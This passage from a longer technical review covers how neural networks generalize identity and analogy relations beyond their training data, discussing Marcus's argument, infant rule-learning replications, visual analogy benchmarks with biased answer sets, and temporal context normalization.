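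Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, doubt that the objection about copying covers all such codes. Michiro Negishi had given a recurrent network two continuous values for each syllable, vowel height and place of articulation, and the network made larger errors on sequences that broke the pattern it had learned. Marcus replied that units of this kind act as variables. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for a recurrent network because its nonlinear activation functions and feedback prevent a value from simply passing through to the output.

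A test can show whether a network extends identity to new items and what its designer had to supply for it to do so. Whether such a network still counts as an alternative to symbols matters to theories of the mind, but test scores cannot settle that question.

### Codes in which every unit takes part

To recognise that two items are the same, a network has to learn which units on one side correspond to which on the other. With a one-hot code, each item has its own pair of units, so training on "rose" and "tulip" does not teach the network anything about the pair for "blicket". If every item is instead a pattern over the same ten units, there are only ten correspondences to learn, and each training item provides evidence about all of them.

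Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, used such a code. They agree with Marcus about one-hot codes and about codes with an on/off unit for each property, but they attribute the failure to the code rather than the network. In their first experiment, each item was a list of ten random numbers. A feedforward network with 100 hidden units received two lists and had to say whether they were identical, as half the pairs were. No pair occurred twice in training, and none of the test items appeared in training. The network beat chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. This result comes from the best of many settings, so it shows that such a network can learn equality but not how reliably it does.

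This task has a simple solution. For each of the ten positions, one hidden unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Their sum is |a − b|. Adding these sums over all positions gives 0 if the items are identical and a positive number otherwise, whatever the items are.

In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM on ABA sequences made from 20 items, then gave it the first item of a sequence from a new vocabulary. To succeed, it had to continue with a different item, return to the first one and stop. A standard output layer with one unit for each word could not have done this because, as Marcus argued, the unit for a new word would have had no training. The researchers therefore had the network output a list of numbers and took the item whose own list was closest as its answer. The network then learned the pattern, but needed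 tens of thousands of training examples.

The code and the new kind of output each remove one of the two obstacles, but neither experiment tests numbers outside the training range. The test items are new lists of numbers drawn from the same distribution as in training, so a network that had learned equality only for numbers of that size would pass. Both experiments are closer to the test with "blicket" than to a test with values ten times larger than any in training.

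Random codes are also not always enough. In *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave recurrent networks short stories set in a coffee shop and asked who filled a role, such as the poet. To answer, the network must reproduce an item from the story, much as it must when completing "a blicket is a". Each word was encoded as a list of 50 random numbers. When training used only six possible names or objects for each role, all four types of network scored 0% on stories with new ones. This was below the 2% expected from guessing, because the networks always answered with an item from training.

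Chen and colleagues then generated new random lists for the characters and objects in every story, so that no network could rely on familiar ones. Two networks with an additional memory, separate from their ordinary hidden units, learned to answer questions about all six roles. The LSTM learned only the role of the main customer, who appears at the same place in every story, and a simpler recurrent network did not learn any role consistently. Larger LSTMs reached only 25 to 30% accuracy overall.

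With the same code, networks therefore failed completely when they had only a few training items, and succeeded when they had an unlimited supply and could store the items. The LSTM of Geiger and colleagues succeeded with 20 items, but each item was a list of only two numbers. This may explain the difference, because 20 points cover a plane far better than a few dozen cover a space of 50 dimensions.

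### Shared weights

The third premise of Marcus's argument applies only if a network learns each weight independently. Convolutional networks do not, because they use the same weights at every position. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested weight sharing on Marcus's copying task with five-digit binary numbers by comparing a fully connected network with a convolutional one, both without hidden units. Both learned the 16 even numbers perfectly. On the 16 odd numbers, the fully connected network averaged 12% accuracy over 100 runs, and the convolutional network averaged 100%.

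The last input unit was off throughout training in both networks. But the convolutional network used the same weights for all five units, so what it learned from the other four applied to the last one too. If the input shifts one place, the output shifts with it. Mitchell and Bowers call this a symmetry of the task, meaning a change to the input that leaves the relation intact.

In their second experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell ABA from ABB sequences of syllables in a one-hot code, and tested it on syllables that never occurred in training. They used a different symmetry this time. An ABA sequence stays ABA if one syllable replaces another throughout, so they shared weights across syllables instead of positions. For each syllable, the network receives three digits that mark where it occurs. In "wo fe wo", the digits are 101 for "wo" and 010 for "fe". In "wo fe fe", they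 are 100 and 011. A set of three weights that responds to 101 therefore detects ABA, whatever the syllable. This network got every test sequence right, while one without shared weights scored 45%, about chance.

The convolutional networks can compute only some of the functions that the unconstrained networks can. They generalized better because this restriction excluded the rules that copy four digits and ignore the fifth. No amount of data from the even numbers could have excluded those rules.

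Marcus had already considered a similar proposal from critics of his drafts, who suggested a network with one input unit and one output unit that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time. He replied that this network could extend identity but that it implemented the instruction "copy each digit in turn". A convolutional layer does the same at all positions at once, so he could make the same reply to it. Mitchell and Bowers partly agree, since they describe algebraic rules and weight sharing as two ways of meeting the same requirement, that the outcome should not depend on which item fills a place.

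The designers chose the symmetry after studying each task, and the layout that solved the copying task would not have worked for the syllable task. But people also depend on recognising the structure of a task. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version of the copying problem in which every position has its own arbitrary symbols and the output lists them in a different order. Nobody could then guess the output for a symbol they had not seen. A fully connected network is in much the same position with the original problem, because nothing in its design indicates that the fifth input corresponds to the fifth output.

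### Built-in comparisons

In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) trained feedforward networks to classify whether two binary strings were equal. With ten-digit strings and a random quarter of the pairs held out, a plain network scored 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wider layers did not help. Deeper networks did slightly better. On three-digit strings, accuracy rose from 55% with one hidden layer to 61% with five. Even when 95% of the ten-digit data was used for training, accuracy never exceeded 68%.

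Training independence does not explain this failure. The researchers held out pairs at random, so with thousands of ten-digit examples every position had been both 0 and 1 in training, and the test pairs lay inside the training space. The failure is also hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores Geiger and colleagues got from a similar network. Geiger's group used continuous numbers, a stream of new pairs and a wide search for good settings, but neither group tested which of these differences mattered. The two results show at least that a code that uses every unit makes equality learnable but does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

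Kopparti and Weyde then added units that compute |x − y| for each pair of corresponding digits. When these units fed into the network alongside its first hidden layer, it reached 100% accuracy at every string length from 2 to 100, and a tenth of the data was enough to train it on ten-digit strings. The units also raised accuracy from 75% to 100% when the network had to judge whether the first string was at least as large a number as the second. But they raised it only from 50% to 58% when the network had to judge whether one string was the reverse of the other, because they compared the first digit of one string with the first digit of the other, not the last.

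A gentler method leaves the network's design alone and only makes some weights more likely than others. In *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations* (2020), Kopparti and Weyde wrote down a table D of default weights, with 1 and −1 on the connections from each pair of corresponding digits and 0 elsewhere. During training they added a penalty for departing from it:

total error = classification error + λ Σ(W − D)²

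Here W stands for the network's actual weights from input to hidden layer and λ for the strength of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, D expresses what the designer expects before seeing any data, and training can still move the weights away from it if the data support a different solution. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 50–55% to 100%, and did so reliably once λ was at least 3. The network could also learn patterns unrelated to equality, though somewhat less well at the largest λ.

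The default weights are the solution described above, in which paired hidden units compute a − b and b − a. Kopparti and Weyde supplied this solution in advance, so their result shows that it survives training and generalizes, but not that a network would discover it. Geiger and colleagues showed that training can find a solution that works as well, given a suitable code and enough varied examples.

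### Comparing items without passing on their content

A unit that computes |x − y| outputs 0 for 3 and 3, and also for 900 and 900. Later layers receive only the result of the comparison, not the values. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call this design a relational bottleneck. If a network's decision depends only on how items relate to each other, its rule cannot be tied to particular items, so the rule still applies to new items as long as the comparison works for them.

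Taylor Webb, Ishan Sinha and Jonathan Cohen built a recurrent network on this principle in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2021). One part of the network turns each picture into a list of numbers and stores it in a memory with a label that the recurrent part supplies. When another picture arrives, the network compares it with the stored ones and passes the labels of any matches to the recurrent part, which has to learn the rule from labels alone. For the pattern ABA, it has to learn that the third picture should bring back the first label, whatever the pictures are.

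The researchers tested the network on pictures of written characters, with tasks that included same/different judgements and ABA-like patterns. It was almost perfect on characters it had not seen in training, even when it had trained on only a handful. Other networks did much worse in those conditions. The network still has to generalize somewhat, because its first part must represent unfamiliar characters distinctly enough for the comparison to work, but this is much easier than learning the rule anew for each character.

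### Unseen symbols in fully connected networks and transformers

For one-hot codes, a symmetry argument shows that the problem of unseen symbols does not depend on the details of backpropagation. Suppose a fully connected network has to decide whether two symbols match. Each position has one input unit for each symbol, and neither X nor Y occurs in training. Swapping the units for X and Y in the second position only changes no training example, and the random starting weights are as likely to take the swapped values as the original ones. But the swap turns the test pair XX into XY. Averaged over many starts, the network must therefore answer "same" equally often for both pairs. If it answers "same" with probability p, it is right with probability p on XX and 1 − p on XY, which averages exactly 50% regardless of how long it trains, how many layers it has or how many other symbols it sees.

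A transformer uses the same embedding for a symbol wherever it occurs, so swapping X and Y in one position also swaps them in every other. This turns XX into YY and XY into YX, which leaves the right answers unchanged. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a transformer could succeed, though it may still fail.

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), Enric Boix-Adserà, Omid Saremi and colleagues studied tasks in which the answer depends on the pattern of repeated symbols in a string and not on which symbols it contains. They proved that fully connected networks fail on such tasks when the test strings use new symbols, while transformers succeed on a large family of them if they train on enough data. They also found that adding two trainable numbers to each of the attention mechanism's parallel units reduced the amount of data needed.

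These theorems support Marcus's claim about the networks he discussed, but they also limit its scope. A transformer uses attention to compare the embeddings of items at different positions in every task, so its designers did not add the comparison to solve identity problems. The transformer is therefore a standard network by the definition used so far, and the failure of fully connected networks does not carry over to it.

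Later work looked for such comparisons inside trained models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues examined how a large language model continues ABA and ABB patterns. They found that early layers mark which items in the prompt repeat, middle layers compute which place in the pattern comes next, and later layers retrieve the item that belongs there. These steps resemble operations on variables closely enough that Marcus could call them an implementation of symbol manipulation, but the model learned them through training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, given the abilities of recent networks, people's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly is no longer good evidence that human minds are symbolic.

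### Do infants extend identity?

The best-known support for the premise about people is *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), in which Marcus and three colleagues played infants two minutes of syllables in either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before, by 40% on average. Results were similar in a second experiment, which removed a cue from the sounds of the consonants, and a third, which used AAB and ABB so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition. A recurrent network with the same training did not distinguish the patterns in new syllables.

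Many researchers then tried to make networks match the infants. As Alhama and Zuidema describe, some changed how they encoded syllables, some gave the network prior experience with language, and others added a component that detects repetition. Much of the dispute was over whether these changes built in the ability the networks were supposed to learn.

The evidence from infants now looks much weaker. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650. They published their plan before collecting the data. They followed the design of the second 1999 experiment but used new syllables that would sound distinct in many languages. Infants looked for about the same time whether or not a sequence followed the familiar pattern. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no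 difference, and 30 of the 31 samples individually showed no significant effect.

The researchers calculated that the data were about 30 times more probable if the pattern had no effect than if it had one. That ratio depends on which effect sizes are considered plausible beforehand, and the researchers treated all sizes as equally plausible, which favours the conclusion of no effect. The estimated effect is more informative. Its confidence interval runs from infants looking about 3% longer at the unfamiliar pattern to about 2% longer at the familiar one, far from the 40% difference in the original study.

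Other evidence agrees only in part. A meta-analysis of 91 studies had found a small average preference for the unfamiliar pattern, about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments. Results varied widely between studies, and meta-analyses of published studies tend to find larger effects than replications planned in advance. A Dutch team tested 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original syllables, method and age group, and also found no effect. The *ManyBabies 3* group closest to the original, 19 7-month-olds from English-speaking homes tested with the same method, showed no effect, but a group that small could have missed a moderate one.

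Looking times are an indirect measure. An infant might learn a pattern and still find both kinds of test sequence equally interesting, so a null result does not prove that infants cannot extend identity. But it does mean the experiment no longer gives good reason to believe they can after two minutes of listening.

This has little effect on the argument about networks. Training independence follows from an equation, and neither the simulations nor the theorem about fully connected networks depends on infant experiments. The premise about people doesn't depend on infants either. Adults copy the final 1, complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", and turn S O C into C O S. Marcus also cited a study in which children under two heard a made-up noun only as the subject of sentences and then used it as an object.

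The result matters more for his further claim that extending such relations requires innate machinery for handling variables. Success at seven months, with hardly any exposure, would have been strong evidence for that. Adults have had decades of practice with copying, matching and reversing, so they may have learned to do this from varied experience, as the networks of Geiger and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues did.

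Researchers often criticized networks for needing thousands of examples where an infant needed a few minutes. The infants in the original design heard 16 different sequences three times each, while the LSTM of Geiger and colleagues needed tens of thousands of training examples to learn ABA. If infants do not reliably learn the pattern from those 48 presentations, we can learn little from that gap about how networks and people differ. Adults who infer a reversal rule from two examples still learn far faster than any network described here, but they have a lifetime of experience with other tasks.

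## Visual analogy tests: held-out values, wrong answers and results

Unlike judging whether two items are identical, solving most analogies requires knowing which item is larger and by how much, because the step from A to B has a direction and a size. Researchers often test such steps with pictures, so the network has to work out sizes and shades from pixels before it can compare them. A program draws each picture from a description, so the experimenters know which values a problem contains.

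### Building problems from relations, attributes and values

Barrett and colleagues based their puzzles on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the bottom-right one missing. The solver chooses the missing panel from eight candidates, so random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

To make a puzzle, the program first samples one to four triples, each consisting of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. The five relations are progression, AND, OR, XOR and consistent union. In a progression, a value increases from panel to panel. Under AND, the third panel contains what both of the other two have; under OR, what at least one has; and under XOR, what exactly one has. In a consistent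 union, the three panels take their values from a common set, such as circle, square and triangle, in any order.

The triple (progression, shape, colour), for example, makes the shade of the shapes increase along a row. The program then picks the shades from ten possible ones. It also picks values for the attributes that no triple mentions, often at random to distract the solver, while making sure they don't form a rule by accident. Finally, it draws the panels.

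An experimenter can withhold something at any of these stages. The table lists the eight versions Barrett and colleagues created, with the accuracy of their best network on each. The validation problems are new but follow the same restrictions as the training problems. The test problems contain what was withheld from training.

| Version | What training lacked | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
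| Neutral | only the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | every other shade and size | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Extrapolation | the upper half of the shades and sizes | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes in one puzzle | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples in one puzzle | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Triples | 7 of 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Line type | all rules about the type of lines | 59.5% | 14.4% |
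| Shape colour | all rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The network behind these scores converts each panel into a list of numbers and rates one candidate at a time. It places the candidate with the eight given panels and calculates

score = f(Σ g(y, z))

where the sum runs over pairs of panels y and z, and f and g are small networks that it learns. This design encourages comparison between panels, and it helped. On the neutral version, a plain convolutional network scored 33.0%, an LSTM 35.8% and a 50-layer convolutional network 42.0%.

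Accuracy fell by 14.6 points from validation to test when the new values lay between trained ones, and by 52.1 points when they lay beyond them. These drops are a fairer measure than the test scores, which Barrett and colleagues advise against comparing directly across versions because the versions differ in difficulty. For instance, the interpolation test score is slightly above the neutral one, probably because each interpolation puzzle draws on only half as many shades and sizes.

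The extrapolation test uses the same relations as the interpolation test, so the network may have failed because it could not perceive the new values properly, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. Their other results make this plausible for size, which the network judged poorly even when the values had occurred in training. On neutral puzzles with a single triple, it scored 80.1% when the rule concerned the number of shapes but only 26.4% when it concerned their size.

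Learning the training puzzles better did not help the network extrapolate. When Barrett and colleagues also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, its validation score in the extrapolation version rose to 93.6%, but its test score fell slightly to 15.5%. The same training raised accuracy on new pairs of attributes from 27.2% to 51.7%. Naming the rule evidently helped the network recombine familiar parts, but not apply them to larger values.

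### Answers that give themselves away

Barrett and colleagues also trained a network that received only the eight candidates. Guessing would score 12.5%, but this network scored 22.4% on the neutral version, so the candidates contained some information about which one was correct. The score of 17.2% on the extrapolation test is therefore weak evidence that the network given the grid transferred anything.

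This leak was small compared with the one in RAVEN, a 2019 dataset of 70,000 puzzles in the same format. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, recount that networks without access to the grid came close to a perfect score because the right answer was usually the candidate with the most common features.

When the wrong answers are near copies of the right one, a solver can find the right answer by counting features. Suppose the right answer is a large black square, and the wrong ones include a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Of these four, three are large, three are black and three are square, and only the right answer has all three majority features.

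This mattered a lot for CoPINet, a network that had apparently outperformed people on RAVEN. It scored 91.4% on the original dataset but 46.1% on I-RAVEN, a repaired version with the same grids but new wrong answers. I-RAVEN builds its candidates by branching. Starting with the large black square, for example, it could add a copy of a different size, then copy both in a different shade, and then copy all four as circles. Each feature now occurs in exactly four of the eight candidates, so counting no longer helps. Networks that receive only these candidates score 12.5%, which is chance. Another attempted repair, RAVEN-FAIR, removed most of the bias, but a network without the grid still scored 17.2%.

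A random hold-out cannot reveal such a flaw, because the test puzzles have it too. Training a network on the answer choices alone is an easy way to check for it. Extrapolation tests need this check as well, because the most common features still identify the right answer when every shape is larger than any in training.

### Wrong answers as training material

The wrong answer choices also affect what a network learns. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019), each problem has two rows. The three panels in the top row show a relation, and the solver completes the bottom row by choosing one of four candidates, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The relation is a progression, AND, OR or XOR, and it can apply to different attributes in the two rows. If the lines in the top row get darker, for example, the bottom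 row may need a growing number of shapes.

Suppose the top row shows OR, and the panels in the bottom row contain a circle and a triangle, then a triangle and a square. The right answer contains all three shapes. In ordinary training, the wrong answers had random values of the right attribute, such as a star and a hexagon. These rarely complete any relation, so a network can ignore the top row and choose the only candidate that completes one. Hill and colleagues confirmed this by hiding the top row from a network, which still reached 97% accuracy after long training.

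They then chose wrong answers that each complete a different relation. In the example, a triangle alone would fit AND, and a circle with a square would fit XOR. Every candidate now fits the bottom row, and only the top row shows which is right. A network that was not given the top row scored 32%.

Hill and colleagues used these contrasting answers to train networks on half of the ten values of each attribute. They withheld every other value to test interpolation and the upper five to test extrapolation. Each network combined a small convolutional network, which processed each panel, with a simple recurrent network.

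| Wrong answers in training | Interpolation, random wrong answers | Interpolation, contrasting | Extrapolation, random wrong answers | Extrapolation, contrasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89% | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Contrasting | 65% | 93% | 45% | 62% |
| Both | 87% | 89% | 39% | 56% |

The network trained with random wrong answers appeared to interpolate well, scoring 89%. Its score halved when the test offered contrasting answers, although the withheld values were the same. Most of its apparent success had come from ignoring the top row.

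Training on contrasting answers also improved extrapolation, from 43% to 62%, but only on tests that offered the same kind of answers. On tests with random wrong answers, both networks scored about 45%. The gain therefore comes partly from practice with one format, but practice can't explain all of it, since the network trained on random answers reached only 44% even in its own format. The study's text attributes the 62% to training on both kinds of answers, but its full results give 56% for that mixture.

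Hill and colleagues found larger benefits when they tested new pairings of familiar attributes, such as transferring a relation from line colour to shape size for the first time. All four network designs they compared improved on these pairings. The score of Barrett and colleagues' design rose from 72% to 95% on a test with both kinds of wrong answers.

Designers must know all the relations to write good wrong answers, which is a practical drawback. Hill and colleagues tested a way around this using lists of numbers, in which the relation was a function such as the minimum or the sum. Networks trained with random wrong answers scored 25%, the same as guessing, and those trained with hand-made contrasting answers scored 89%. When the researchers instead generated many random candidates and trained only on those the network rated highest, the score was 77%. So a program can find useful wrong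 answers, but this experiment tested only new pairings, without numbers beyond the training range.

### Six regions and seven choices

The puzzles of Barrett and Hill test extrapolation only from the lower half of a range to the upper half. The Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge, by Webb and colleagues, tests it much further beyond the training range. Each problem is a four-term analogy between green squares on a grey background. The squares vary in brightness, size, horizontal position and vertical position, with 42 levels of each.

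Only one of these dimensions changes in each problem. Size level n corresponds to a width of 2n + 1 pixels, so a problem with levels 2:4::3:5 shows squares 5, 9, 7 and 11 pixels wide. The network has to choose the last square from seven candidates. The six wrong candidates differ from the right one only in width. Random guessing would be correct 1/7 of the time, or 14.3%.

Region 1 contains levels 1 to 7 of every dimension, Region 2 contains levels 8 to 14, and so on up to Region 6, with levels 36 to 42. Squares in Region 1 are small, dim and near the upper left, while those in Region 6 are large, bright and further to the lower right. If the six wrong candidates are all different, the seven choices cover every level in the region, so counting features would not reveal the right answer, the way it did in RAVEN.

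Training uses only Region 1, where the widest square is 15 pixels wide. The narrowest square in Region 6 is 73 pixels wide. Each region has 19,040 problems, as does each factor from 2 to 6 in the scale split.

The basic network has a convolutional encoder, which turns each picture into 256 numbers, and an LSTM, which reads the numbers for A, B, C and one candidate in turn and produces a score. The network repeats this for all seven candidates and picks the one with the highest score. After long training, it answered 94.8% of problems correctly in Region 1. Accuracy dropped to 23.9% in Region 2, whose squares are only slightly larger and brighter than those used in training, and to 16.7% in Region 6. On scaled problems, accuracy was 20.9% at a factor of 2 and 16.7% at a factor of 6.

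The sharp drop in accuracy at the first step beyond the training range is more informative than the low final score. If the network had learned the relation but perceived large squares slightly less well, accuracy should have declined gradually, but most of the drop had already occurred by Region 2.

### Temporal context normalization

Webb and colleagues proposed a small change to the network, which they call temporal context normalization. Before the LSTM receives the four pictures of a candidate analogy, the network rescales each encoder unit's four values relative to one another. Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ be one unit's values for A, B, C and the candidate. The network calculates their mean and their spread:

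μ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

σ = √( [(z₁ − μ)² + (z₂ − μ)² + (z₃ − μ)² + (z₄ − μ)²] / 4 + ε )

It then replaces each value zₜ with

γ · (zₜ − μ) / σ + β

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0.

The table shows the effect in a simplified case where a unit's value equals the size level and ε, γ and β are left out. It lists the analogy 2:4::3:5, one version with 7 added to each term, one with each term multiplied by 3, and one with a wrong answer.

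| Problem | Values | μ | σ | Normalized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Shifted by 7 | 9, 11, 10, 12 | 10.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Stretched by 3 | 6, 12, 9, 15 | 10.5 | 3.354 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Wrong answer | 2, 4, 3, 7 | 4 | 1.871 | −1.07, 0, −0.53, 1.60 |

The original, shifted and stretched problems become identical. Adding a constant to every value changes the mean μ by the same amount, so subtracting μ removes the constant. Multiplying every value by a positive number multiplies both zₜ − μ and σ by that number, so dividing by σ cancels it.

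The right answer also becomes easy to recognise. An analogy is correct when B − A = D − C, or A + D = B + C. Normalized values always add up to zero, so in a correct analogy both sums are zero. In the first three rows of the table, the first and last values cancel, but in the row with the wrong answer they add up to 0.53. Four values normalized in this way also always lie between −1.73 and 1.73. However large the squares are, the LSTM receives numbers within the range it was trained on, so this part of the network interpolates rather than extrapolates.

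With this change, accuracy rose in every test region and at every scale. The table compares the change with several alternatives, only some of which were included in the scale test. All figures are averages over eight trained networks.

| Normalization | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 6 | Scale 2 | Scale 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context | 99.1% | 77.0% | 61.6% | 77.8% | 48.7% |
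| Temporal context, misaligned window | 55.3% | 41.5% | 31.6% | – | – |
| Over 4 pictures from different problems | 83.4% | 56.1% | 46.3% | – | – |
| Over 32 pictures from different problems | 99.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% | 18.3% | 21.2% |
| None | 94.8% | 23.9% | 16.7% | 20.9% | 16.7% |

As a control, Webb and colleagues misaligned the normalization window. They joined the problems of a training batch into one long sequence and normalized over five pictures at a time instead of four, so each window mixed terms from two problems. The low scores show that the window has to match the problem. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation, because this network had not learned even the training region properly. Its score fell 24 points between Region 1 and Region 6, less than the 37 points the properly aligned network lost.

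Normalizing over four pictures from different problems tests whether a small sample is enough to produce the benefit. It came second, well behind the aligned version. Webb and colleagues were surprised that it helped at all, and they suspect that small samples add noise during training that keeps the network from relying on exact values.

### How much of the answer normalization supplies

The tests shift or stretch every term of a problem, and temporal context normalization cancels exactly these changes. One could therefore object that Webb and colleagues built the answer into the network. They chose the operation to match the symmetries of the task, and they specified which four pictures belong together. In this respect, the normalization resembles the units that compute |x − y| in Kopparti and Weyde's networks.

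Webb and colleagues reply that the result was "far from obvious a priori". Normalization cancels shifts in the encoder's output, not in the squares, and the encoder had processed only small, dim squares. Suppose the output of one encoder unit equals the size level up to 10 and stays at 10 for larger squares. The correct analogy 9:11::10:12 then reaches the normalization step as 9, 10, 10, 10. Replacing 12 with a wrong answer of 13 gives the same four numbers, so no later step can distinguish the two answers. The method works only if the encoder's output keeps changing in roughly equal steps beyond the training range.

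For each trained network, Webb and colleagues measured the direction in which the encoder's outputs varied most. With temporal context normalization, a square's position along this direction was close to a linear function of its size, brightness or location, and this pattern largely held in the test regions. Without normalization, the position rose and fell as that property increased, even in the training region. The encoder and the LSTM train together, so the normalization step between them changed what the encoder learned.

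Results for the separate dimensions fit this account. In Region 6, the normalized network scored 87.0% on brightness, 77.0% on size, 56.5% on vertical position and 37.3% on horizontal position. Each pixel in the square already holds its brightness as a number, so the encoder has little to compute. Convolutional layers, by contrast, tend to discard location. Mondal and colleagues later avoided this difficulty by giving the network a ready-made code for points on a grid.

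The designers built in the symmetry, and the network learned the encoder's even steps and the rule for recognising a correct candidate during training. Since the LSTM and the training problems stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that the ordinary network failed because of how it represented magnitudes. But it cannot show that a network would discover the symmetry from examples in Region 1, and the network without normalization did not discover it.

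The symmetry also has to suit the relation. Sums do not stay true when every term shifts by the same amount, so a network that receives only the normalized values could not learn to add. Even for suitable relations, the network loses the absolute size, which some tasks need. Webb and colleagues met this problem when they had a network predict the next image of a square that was smoothly growing or shrinking and moving, and they solved it by storing the mean and spread and restoring them after the prediction. On squares nearly three times as large as those in training, the average squared error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0675 without normalization. This result is harder to attribute to the format of the test, because the network had to produce an image instead of choosing from candidates.

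The method also improved extrapolation on the puzzles of Hill and colleagues, and it helped more when the designers used more knowledge of the task. The original network scored 62%. Normalizing over the whole problem raised the score to 67.6%, and normalizing the two rows separately raised it to 74.2%. Normalizing them separately suits this test because the top row has familiar values and the bottom row has new ones.

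Other researchers soon used the technique routinely. Pham, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Indirection Neural Estimator for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization*, applied it to four of the five networks they compared with their own. Scores for networks that use the technique don't show what a standard network can do, because it builds in a symmetry chosen for analogies.

### Results up to 2025

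Accuracy on puzzles that resemble the training set has risen much faster than accuracy on puzzles that differ from it. In their 2022 survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk found that fewer than half of the methods tested on the puzzles of Barrett and colleagues had scores on any version other than the neutral one. One that did, MLRN, reached 98.0% on the neutral version and 14.9% on the extrapolation version.

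Later networks show the same gap. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) introduced a network called PoNG and compared it with several others, including DRNet (2024) and the network from *Slot Abstractors* (2024). *Johnny* (2025) describes a network that maps the parts of each image onto 256 learned components and trains by ranking all 256 as possible answers, so that it depends less on the wrong answers supplied.

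| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, 2018 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| DRNet, 2024 | 99.1% | 83.8% | 22.2% |
| *Slot Abstractors*, 2024 | 91.5% | 91.6% | 39.3% |
| PoNG, 2025 | 98.1% | 75.2% | 19.9% |
| *Johnny*, 2025 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 18.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

PoNG includes temporal context normalization. To measure how much this helps, Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed it and tested the network on variants of I-RAVEN in which one attribute stays constant within each row in training but follows a different rule in the test. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.9 points when that attribute was colour and by 6.9 points when it was size, but hardly changed on ordinary I-RAVEN. Normalization therefore helped the network apply known rules to an attribute that had never varied that way in training, but the full network still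 scored only 19.9% on new values in the puzzles of Barrett and colleagues.

One possible reason is that those panels contain several shapes and lines. If the encoder summarises a whole panel, its output may not change in even steps as the shapes grow, which leaves normalization with no regular pattern to use. The network from *Slot Abstractors* identifies separate objects before comparing them, and it has by far the best extrapolation score in the table. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the networks differ in many other ways.

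Extra information about the rules still does not help with larger values. When the basic version of the *Johnny* network also learned from labels for each puzzle's rules, its accuracy on new pairs of attributes rose from 29.3% to 98.0%, but its accuracy on extrapolation fell from 18.7% to 13.0%, about the level of guessing. Barrett and colleagues found the same contrast in 2018, though with a much smaller gain on new pairs.

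PoNG scored 98% on interpolation and 68% on extrapolation on Hill and colleagues' puzzles with contrasting answers. The best extrapolation score in the same comparison was 74%, no higher than the one Webb and colleagues published in 2020. These networks had all trained on puzzles of this kind. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025) describes a single model that trained only on other visual puzzles and scored about 30% on these, slightly better than guessing. Language models can also attempt Raven-type puzzles, but their training range is usually unknown, so their scores have to be tested in a different way.

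*GenVP* (2025) adds evidence that perception causes some of the failures. Its network performed well on new colours and on sizes between the trained ones, but poorly on sizes outside the trained range. These included objects much smaller than any in training, and the decline was concentrated in layouts where objects are already small and the encoder had trouble extracting any features. A low score on such puzzles can therefore mean either that the network never learned the relation in a general form, or that it learned the relation but could not extract the values from the image. Tests that supply the quantities directly as numbers avoid this ambiguity.

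## Arithmetic on quantities: numbers larger than any in training

If each number enters a network as the value of a single unit, the network doesn't have to interpret pictures or line up digits. Experimenters usually train it on sums or products of numbers from one interval, such as 1 to 2, and test it on larger numbers, such as 2 to 6. They also measure its error on new numbers from the training interval, because a network that fails there has not learned the task at all. If the error is small inside the interval and large outside it, the network has fitted a curve that matches the operation only near its training examples.

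### Copying a number

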